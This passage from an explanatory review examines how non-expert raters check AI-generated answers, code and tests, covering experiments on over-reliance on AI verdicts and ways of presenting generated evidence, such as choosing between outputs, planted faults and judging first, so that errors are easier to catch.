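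On 280 sentences, this share was 62% or less, and the AI's verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences because people did better than the AI on them. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's output, with an average of 72 people per group. The table shows three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | Correct on all 280 sentences | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
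|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

One caption in the paper lists the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but the statistical analysis uses 67.3%, which also fits the other two figures in that row. The 45% is not in the paper's text but follows from the other figures in the row.

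Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate when the AI was right, but much less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy alone would have shown a small, statistically insignificant benefit. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations improved less when the AI was right, but were no less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

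The harm from verdicts with reasoning is well supported (p < .001). The overall benefit of quotations is less certain, because its p-value of .023 comes from one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and quotations did not significantly outperform most of the other kinds of help. Search results without selected quotations made little difference, with raters right 68.7% of the time. A "debate" in which one output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not also made little difference. Raters in that group were right 64.9% of the time, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it.

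The over-reliance is hard to attribute to carelessness, because raters took longer with every kind of assistance than without it and saw repeated warnings, in the instructions and on the display, that the AI could be wrong. These figures include both kinds of error, since a wrong verdict from the AI could lead raters to accept an inaccurate sentence or reject an accurate one.

The experiments do not show whether raters became too confident. Raters reported how sure they were of each judgment, on a four-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but Jain and colleagues did not use these ratings in their analysis. A rater who followed a wrong verdict may have been certain of it or may have deferred to the AI despite doubts.

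### Raters with more practice or more pay

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of raters, many of whom had gained experience with fact-checking. An average of 471 people took part in each. Without help, raters were right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Practice is the likely reason, although weaker raters may also have dropped out.

The quotations no longer produced a significant improvement. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unassisted raters. This may be because practised raters already find most of the information in the quotations on their own, while AI verdicts that are wrong four times in ten can still lead them away from a correct judgment.

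Non-experts are the people most likely to benefit from good evidence, but a developer who tests an aid on new raters cannot assume that the aid will still help those raters after months of work.

Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem. In another experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgments were correct. Among unassisted raters, the bonus improved accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who had the same bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than the unassisted raters. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study, by contrast, a larger bonus reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. One possible reason for the difference is that anyone could solve a maze with enough effort, whereas a rater who tries harder to check a fact may still find nothing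 that settles it.

### Confidence in insecure code

An experiment on computer security is a major source of the concern that AI assistance gives people false confidence. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks, such as encrypting a message. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 could not.

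Assisted participants were less likely than unassisted participants to write secure code on four of the five tasks. On the message-signing task, for example, 3% of assisted participants wrote secure code, compared with 21% of unassisted participants. Yet on all five tasks, assisted participants rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than unassisted participants rated theirs.

The experiment is often the first evidence readers see of a confidence gap, but its numbers are small. After the researchers controlled for programming experience, security training and student status, the overall effect on security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056), and no effect on an individual task met the threshold they had set to allow for multiple comparisons. On the encryption task, participants who wrote insecure solutions rated the security of those solutions at 3.5 on average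 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but only two unassisted participants wrote insecure solutions.

The assistant gave one participant a working but insecure program for signing messages. The participant wrote some tests, saw the program pass them and submitted it. The tests checked only whether the program worked, not whether it was secure.

Later experiments have not consistently found the same pattern. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no program in either condition was fully secure, although the developers knew the researchers would assess security.

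Most developers nevertheless believed that their solutions were secure, with or without Copilot. Across the two tasks, they acknowledged that their solution was insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings. Most developers were already overconfident without Copilot, which left little room for it to increase their overconfidence.

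Mousavi and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments with mixed results for security itself. In one, with 58 students, using Codex increased critical security faults by at most 10%. In the other, with 25 students and professionals, Copilot improved security only on more complex problems.

All these participants wrote code with the assistant's help, whereas a rater judges an answer she did not write. The results are only indirect evidence about raters because the assistant changes both the quality of the code and the participant's opinion of it. A rater has put less effort into the answer, which could make her either more critical or less attentive.

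### What could make people surer

Raters could become more confident because an explanation is easy to read, because it contains a lot of material, or because they mistake the AI's agreement for confirmation. The experiments above provide more evidence about the amount of material than about the other two causes.

Wang and colleagues directly varied the length of the AI's explanations, but the format changed too. For the articles in their experiment, the bullet-point explanations averaged 54 words and the one-sentence explanations averaged 25. Participants changed 37 of 186 judgments after the longer explanations and 14 of 186 after the shorter ones. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its label in 32 of 76 cases with the longer explanations and 10 of 68 with the shorter ones.

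However, the longer explanations raised people's confidence by practically the same amount as the shorter ones, once the researchers adjusted for differences such as initial confidence. Additional material may therefore persuade people to change their answers without adding to their confidence. Because the researchers generated the two kinds of explanation separately, the AI's label differed for 8 of the 60 articles, but the effect on changed judgments remained when they excluded those articles.

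Jain and colleagues' results also suggest that more text does not by itself cause over-reliance. The debate contained about twice as much text as any other form of assistance, yet raters did not over-rely on it. They over-relied when they saw a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score. A verdict alone had no clearly significant effect, but the result was close enough to significance that a moderate effect is possible.

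Ease of reading is a plausible cause, because when something is easy to follow, people may conclude that it is true or that they have understood it. None of these experiments isolated this effect. Wang and colleagues' longer explanations scored as slightly easier to read on a standard formula, but their length and content differed too. Kaufman and colleagues' English comments on generated conditions also differed in what they left out. A direct test would show raters the same explanation and verdict, written clearly for some and awkwardly for others, and ask both groups how sure they were.

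Agreement between a rater and an AI is sometimes evidence that the rater is right. If she judges an article to be left-leaning and the AI independently labels it the same way, she should become more confident. How much more depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

In Wang and colleagues' data, participants' first judgments agreed with the AI's label 228 times, and the shared label matched the reference in 125 of those cases (55%). Participants' first judgments matched the reference 47% of the time overall, so those that agreed with the AI were only 8 percentage points more likely to match. If people and the AI had erred independently and divided their errors equally between the two wrong labels, a shared label would have been right about 63% of the time. But people and the AI often made the same mistake, partly because both labelled too many articles as center.

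A participant who treated the AI as an independent second reader would therefore have gained too much confidence when it agreed with them. The comparison of 0.46 and 0.45 points does not prove that participants reasoned this way, because it separates cases by whether the AI matched the reference, which participants could not see. A test of this explanation would separate cases by whether the AI matched the participant, and would vary whether participants believed the AI had reached its label independently.

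In the puzzle experiment, average confidence did not rise when students saw the AI's answer. This may not count against the explanation, because confidence could have risen among students whose answer matched the AI's and fallen among those whose answer differed. Disagreements were common, partly because the researchers had chosen difficult puzzles.

The simplest alternative is that people become surer whenever they consider a question again. The students' confidence did not rise at their second rating, so reconsidering does not always make people surer. Still, neither experiment had a group that only reconsidered its answers, so researchers cannot tell how much of the final rise came from the explanation.

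### When a pass works like a verdict

The aids in these experiments supplied labels, verdicts, quotations, explanations or code, but not generated tests as evidence for an answer. The results carry over to generated tests only if raters treat a pass as a verdict, as they might if they saw only a report that all the tests passed. They would then probably follow that verdict whether it was right or wrong, as the fact-checkers did with the AI's verdicts. It is less clear whether they would also become too confident, because students in the puzzle experiment did not become more confident after seeing the AI's answer alone.

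Like the quotations, individual tests give a rater something she can use to reach her own conclusion, but they are less trustworthy because the model itself writes the expected results. Jain and colleagues' software made sure that every quotation came word for word from a web page, so the AI could choose misleading passages but could not invent them. If the shop owner reads in a generated test that a $50 order should be charged for delivery, she is reading the model's judgment, and she has to compare it with her own rule to find out that it is wrong.

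## Ways of presenting generated evidence that make errors easier to catch

A tool can show the shop owner that a $50 order passed its test, or it can ask her what delivery on a $50 order should cost. If it shows her the pass, the model's expected result stands unless she objects. If it asks her first, she has no result to defer to, and an error in the test shows up when her answer differs from the model's. But she may answer wrongly, and she can answer only for the orders the tool shows her, so the method's success depends heavily on which orders the tool picks and how it handles a wrong answer.

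### Choosing between outputs

Zhong and colleagues dealt with both problems in the method that let non-programmers select database queries. It has four steps:

1. The code model Codex writes up to 4,000 queries for one request. Software groups queries that behave alike and keeps the 16 most common groups as candidates. The more often Codex wrote a candidate, the higher its starting probability.
2. Software generates large random databases, picks one that separates the candidates well, and deletes records until a person can take it in.
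3. A person reads the request and the small database, then chooses the correct output from up to six options or answers "none of the above".
4. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the candidates that produce the chosen output and lowers the others. Each person answers up to three questions per request.

In the earlier request for students with both a cat and a dog, for example, the database is informative because two students are named Alice. If no two students shared a first name, the faulty query would give the same output as a correct one, and a person's choice of output would not help tell the queries apart.

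For a candidate s, an input i and a response r, the update in the fourth step is

new p(s) ∝ p(s) × p(r | s(i))

Here s(i) is the candidate's output, and p(r | s(i)) is the chance that a person would respond r if that output were correct. Zhong and colleagues at first assumed that people answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so a single response can make a candidate less likely but can't eliminate it.

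The method looks for the input with the highest expected information gain:

IG(i) = H(p) − E[H(new p)]

H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The entropy H measures the remaining uncertainty, in bits, about which candidate is correct. E is the average over the responses a person might give.

Suppose a model writes the delivery program many times and produces four versions. The owner received the most common one, and she answers 90% of questions correctly. Asking her about an $80 order with a 2 kg parcel has an information gain of zero, because all four versions give it free shipping. Asking about a $50 order with a 25 kg parcel gains 0.36 bits. Asking about either order in the next table gains 0.51 bits, because those orders divide the versions most evenly.

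| Version ships free | Starting probability | After she answers "charge" for $80, 25 kg | After she also answers "free" for $50, 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or more, up to 20 kg (correct) | 20% | 43% | 80% |
| More than $50, up to 20 kg | 20% | 43% | 9% |
| $50 or more, any weight | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| More than $50, any weight (received) | 40% | 10% | 2% |

Two easy questions are enough to make the correct version the clear favourite, although the model seldom wrote it.

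### How well the students chose

The 11 non-programmers were university students who had no experience with the query language and were not studying computer science. After a 12-minute video tutorial, they answered questions about 240 requests. The databases they saw averaged about eight records.

| Difficulty of request | Codex's most common query correct | Students' selection correct | Original experts correct | A correct query among the candidates |
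|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students did as well as the database experts who had written queries for these requests, but the experts had worked without candidates from a model. Two of the researchers also used the same system to decide which queries were correct, which led them to correct 61 of the experts' 240 queries. Like the students, they could have missed any fault that the system cannot expose.

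Individual students chose the right option only 72% of the time. The final selections were still fairly accurate because the method combined answers from an average of 2.5 people per request with Codex's starting probabilities.

The last column shows that none of the candidates was correct for 12% of the requests. Better raters could not have fixed this, because the questions only help them choose among the existing candidates. In the shop example, suppose every version the model writes ignores weight. All of them would ship an $80 order with a 25 kg parcel free, so asking about that order would have zero information gain and the tool would never do it. Adding a "none of the above" option would not help, because the owner would never see the order for which they would choose it.

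Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe a similar tool that can get its candidates from several models or create them by altering an existing candidate. Adding one version that enforces the weight limit would be enough to make the heavy parcel appear as an example. Their tool shows people two examples at a time, such as possible dates for a pattern that should recognise valid ones, and they accept or reject each. If their answers rule out every candidate, the tool reports that none fits.

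In experiments, people judged text patterns and access rules significantly more accurately with the tool. With a third notation, which describes how a system should behave over time, novices did as well as people with relevant training. The method works only for restricted notations where software can calculate exactly how two candidates differ, so it would not transfer directly to every program.

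### Approving a result or supplying one

TiCoder, the tool that Fakhoury and colleagues tested with 15 programmers, also favours inputs on which candidate programs disagree, but a model proposes the result. Each participant did three tasks, one with each of the assistant's three versions. In each task, they had to identify the one correct program among five. With two of the versions, participants first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that conflicted with their answers.

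| | No tests | Approve or reject each test | Write the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Approving or rejecting tests significantly improved correctness (p = 0.001), while writing the output did not. Both versions reduced the workload, but the differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

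With simulated users who never made a mistake, writing the output worked better than simply approving or rejecting. On a standard set of short Python problems, one written output raised GPT-4's success rate from 67.1% to 84.8%, while one approval or rejection raised it to 81.6%. An exact output can rule out more programs, but real people can get it wrong, as did half of those who had to supply one in the missing-number task described earlier.

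Some tools would help less than TiCoder did, because Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs. Users could give the same approvals to a set of tests like the three for 2 kg parcels without eliminating the program that ignores weight.

### Watching the program work

A rater can also look at the steps between input and output. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that continuously displays the values a program calculates on each line. The 17 participants, mostly students who programmed in Python, had ten minutes per task to assess five AI suggestions and submit a solution. Eight saw the live values, and nine had to run the code themselves to see its output.

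One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically. None of the suggestions was fully correct. Three people without live values submitted a solution without noticing that it handled ties wrongly. One of them had not run the code, and another had relied partly on a comment that described the code as breaking ties alphabetically. Five of the eight people with live values noticed the tie by looking at the intermediate counts.

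The other task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions to trust. Ferdowsi and colleagues count these cases as under-reliance.

Nobody with live values failed in either way, but the difference between people with and without them was not significant for either task (p = 0.206 for each). Across both tasks, five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but this comparison was not part of the study's own analysis.

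The median time on the letter-pair task was nearly four minutes longer with live values, though again this could be due to chance. The difference disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had submitted wrong solutions, since accepting a wrong answer quickly saves time.

Lay raters would need the values in words or in a familiar layout. Virk and Liu's own tests of new formats gave mixed results, but they cite research in which splitting AI-generated spreadsheet code into helper columns made errors easier to diagnose. For the delivery program, such columns could show "order value: $50", "more than $50: no" and "delivery: charged". The owner would see at once where the boundary is wrong. She would find the other fault only if she noticed that there is no column for weight.

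### Requirements beside the tests

A list of the task's requirements, with the tests for each one beside it, would make that gap visible.

| Requirement | Generated test |
|---|---|
| An order under $50 pays for delivery | $30, 2 kg: charge |
| An order of exactly $50 ships free | $50, 2 kg: charge |
| An order over $50 ships free | $80, 2 kg: free |
| A parcel over 20 kg pays for delivery | None |

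The second row contradicts itself, and the last one is empty. The owner can find both problems by reading across the table, without having to think of heavy parcels herself.

The closest evidence comes from a tool that links requests to programs rather than to tests. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which translates a program into structured English, links it to the sentences of the request, and asks the user about apparent mismatches. With GPT-5.4 and simulated users, 91.9% of programs for a set of difficult tasks ended up correct, compared with 72.3% without the links. This supports linking as a way to find mismatches, but a model used the links to decide what to ask, and the simulated users had access to a correct solution.

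Yuan and colleagues also compared their tool with TiCoder and two others in a study of eight people, four of whom had little programming experience. Participants rated the new tool highest for finding problems and for confidence in using the code, and said it took less effort than TiCoder. However, only 16 tasks were completed with each tool, and the ratings alone cannot show whether the participants' confidence was justified.

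A list drawn from the request will omit anything the user did not write down. Yuan and colleagues examined about 400 faults in programs by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that more than 80% were visible in the English description. Of those, 44 to 47% arose because the request left something unspecified. For instance, the delivery rule does not mention discount codes, so the table would have no row for them, but the owner might notice from a description how the program handles them.

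### Judging before seeing the results

If the owner writes down the right charge for several orders before the test results appear, the model's expected results cannot influence her. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that check code for security flaws, lists deciding beforehand as one of the measures that earlier research found to reduce over-reliance in people.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a model's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. A wrong first judgment can be hard to give up, and the proposal leaves open whether this step would reduce harmful reliance on the model or strengthen the accountant's own mistakes.

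*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested an AI judge that had to solve each task before seeing the answer it was to assess. On one coding task, this eliminated the undeserved credit that answers gained when software selected them for high scores from the judge, but on a task the judge could not solve, it made outcomes worse. This suggests that the method's effect depends on whether the judge's own answer is right. People may behave differently, but a lay rater who first works out a wrong answer would have a similar problem.

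What the owner judges first therefore matters. Before seeing the tests, she can say what delivery on a $50 order should cost, but she cannot usefully judge the code. Even if she starts with orders, she will find the weight fault only if they include a heavy parcel.

Recording judgments in this order can also help a company that collects ratings measure how much generated tests change raters' judgments. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants gave a prediction and their confidence before and after AI advice, so the researchers could calculate how far the advice had moved them. Companies need to measure this effect because raters may still work carelessly even when the steps are in a sensible order. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), for example, describes a research process in which people make key decisions before they can see the results, but it does not measure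 how long they spend on those decisions or what they look at.

### Planting faults to test the tests

A tool could run the tests on programs with known errors, so that the owner doesn't have to guess how strict the tests are. Suppose she has corrected the $50 test to expect free delivery, and the tool runs the tests on six faulty programs.

| Planted fault | Do the three tests catch it? |
|---|---|
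| Charges for an order of exactly $50 | Yes |
| Charges for every order | Yes |
| Ships every order free | Yes |
| Ignores weight | No |
| Sets the weight limit at 10 kg | No |
| Applies the weight limit to each item | No |

A score of three out of six is a warning, but the list is more useful because she can see from it that every missed fault concerns weight. The faults have to come from the rule and from common mistakes with such rules. Altering the program she received is not enough, because it has no weight check to break.

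A good score could itself cause over-trust. Suppose the tests catch 90% of the planted faults but only 50% of the faults in programs that models actually write. If 60% of programs are right and 95% of those pass, a rater who assumes the 90% applies to real faults will be 93% sure that a passing program is right, when she should be about 74% sure. Developers would need to compare planted faults with real ones before showing raters such a score. None of the experiments with raters described so far included one, so its effect on their judgment is unknown.

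### Tests from another source

Someone who has not seen the program cannot copy its faults into the tests. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, the models detected more faults when they worked from the task description alone. Having a second model write the tests costs little more, but it may misread the rule in the same way as the first.

The owner can check the program against her own past invoices, provided that she charged correctly. If 10 of every 1,000 orders are heavy parcels that the program would wrongly ship free, 50 invoices chosen at random have only about a 40% chance of including at least one. If she instead picks the heaviest parcel among the orders over $50, she will find the fault with a single invoice. However, past invoices cannot be used to check a rule she has just introduced, and they may not include unusual cases.

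### Seeding known answers to check the raters

A manager of raters can measure how well they detect errors by mixing in answers already known to be right or wrong. Researchers use a similar method. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 students each reviewed ten AI explanations of school mathematics problems in one of four formats. Some of the explanations contained planted errors.

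Seeded wrong answers can reveal over-trust in generated tests only if they pass those tests. If they fail, a rater who simply follows the test report would reject them and appear careful. The seeded set also needs right answers, some with a failing test, because otherwise a rater could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

A few seeds give only a rough estimate of one rater's false acceptance rate, so they are better for monitoring a whole group than for judging individuals. If a rater accepts 4 of 10 wrong seeds, the 95% confidence interval for her rate is 12% to 74%. If she accepts 20 of 50, the interval is 26% to 55%.

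Zhong and colleagues rewarded careful work by checking students' responses against known answers. Students earned $15 for a batch of 30 requests, with a bonus of $5 if more than 85% of their responses matched the researchers' answers and $10 if more than 95% did. This method requires someone to establish the correct answers first, and in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, a bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

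Zhong and colleagues also estimated each student's error rate from how often the student agreed with the others and with Codex, without using the known answers. This takes less work, but it would be a poor way to detect over-trust. If all the raters deferred to the same model, they would agree with it and with one another, and the estimate would make them look reliable.

### Which error each measure would expose

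The next table shows the measures applied to three errors: the wrong expected result for the $50 order, the missing heavy parcel, and the later misreading where the program and its test both apply the weight limit to each item.

| Measure | Wrong $50 result | No heavy parcel | Limit applied to each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between outputs | If the candidates disagree at $50 | If a candidate checks weight | If a candidate weighs the whole parcel |
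| Displaying the program's steps | Yes | If she notices that weight is absent | Yes, for a parcel with several items |
| Requirements beside tests | Yes | Yes | Only if she checks the expected result |
| Judging first | If she judges a $50 order | If she judges a heavy parcel | If she judges a parcel with several items |
| Planted faults | If one charges for a $50 order | If one ignores weight | If one makes this mistake |
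| Independent tests | If they include a $50 order | If they include a heavy parcel | If their author reads the rule correctly |

All of these entries depend on her knowing her own rule and reading what she is shown. Seeded answers are not included because they would only show how often raters overlook errors like these, without exposing an error in this program.

### Time and false rejections

In Zhong and colleagues' study, a batch of 30 requests took one to two hours. An average of 2.5 people worked on each request, so each final selection took roughly 5 to 10 minutes of work in total. Some students found the task boring, and some questions required tiring arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. With GPT-5.4, Yuan and colleagues' tool asked about 9 questions per ordinary programming task and 86 per quantitative finance task. Few lay people would answer all 86 with equal care.

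A short question can be worth asking even when a full inspection isn't worth doing. In the earlier example, a $10 inspection after the strict tests would have saved the owner only $8.70 on average. A question that takes $1 worth of her time is worth asking even if it exposes only 6% of the remaining faults.

Each question can also lead a rater to reject something correct. On ordinary tasks, about a third of the questions from Yuan and colleagues' tool concerned code that needed no change. With GPT-5.4, that was three questions per task. In TiCoder, one wrong answer about a test removes every correct program. If a rater answers 10% of questions wrong and each error removes the correct program, that program remains after three questions 73% of the time. At the 28% error rate of the students in Zhong and colleagues' study, it would remain 37% of the time.

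Requiring two contrary answers before removing a program raises the chance that the correct program survives from 73% to 97%, if the errors are independent. Prasad and colleagues adopted such a rule after many people in early trials eliminated every candidate, and this then happened less often. But wrong candidates also survive longer, so people have to answer more questions.

Forcing people to answer questions they cannot answer causes much of the harm. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential in practice to let people skip a test, and in Prasad and colleagues' tool an "unsure" response counts neither for nor against any candidate program. If the owner has never decided whether the weight limit applies to an order shipped in two parcels, a guess may remove the program she would have wanted. Skipping the question keeps that program among the candidates, but she will still have to decide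 on the rule before she can tell whether the program is right.
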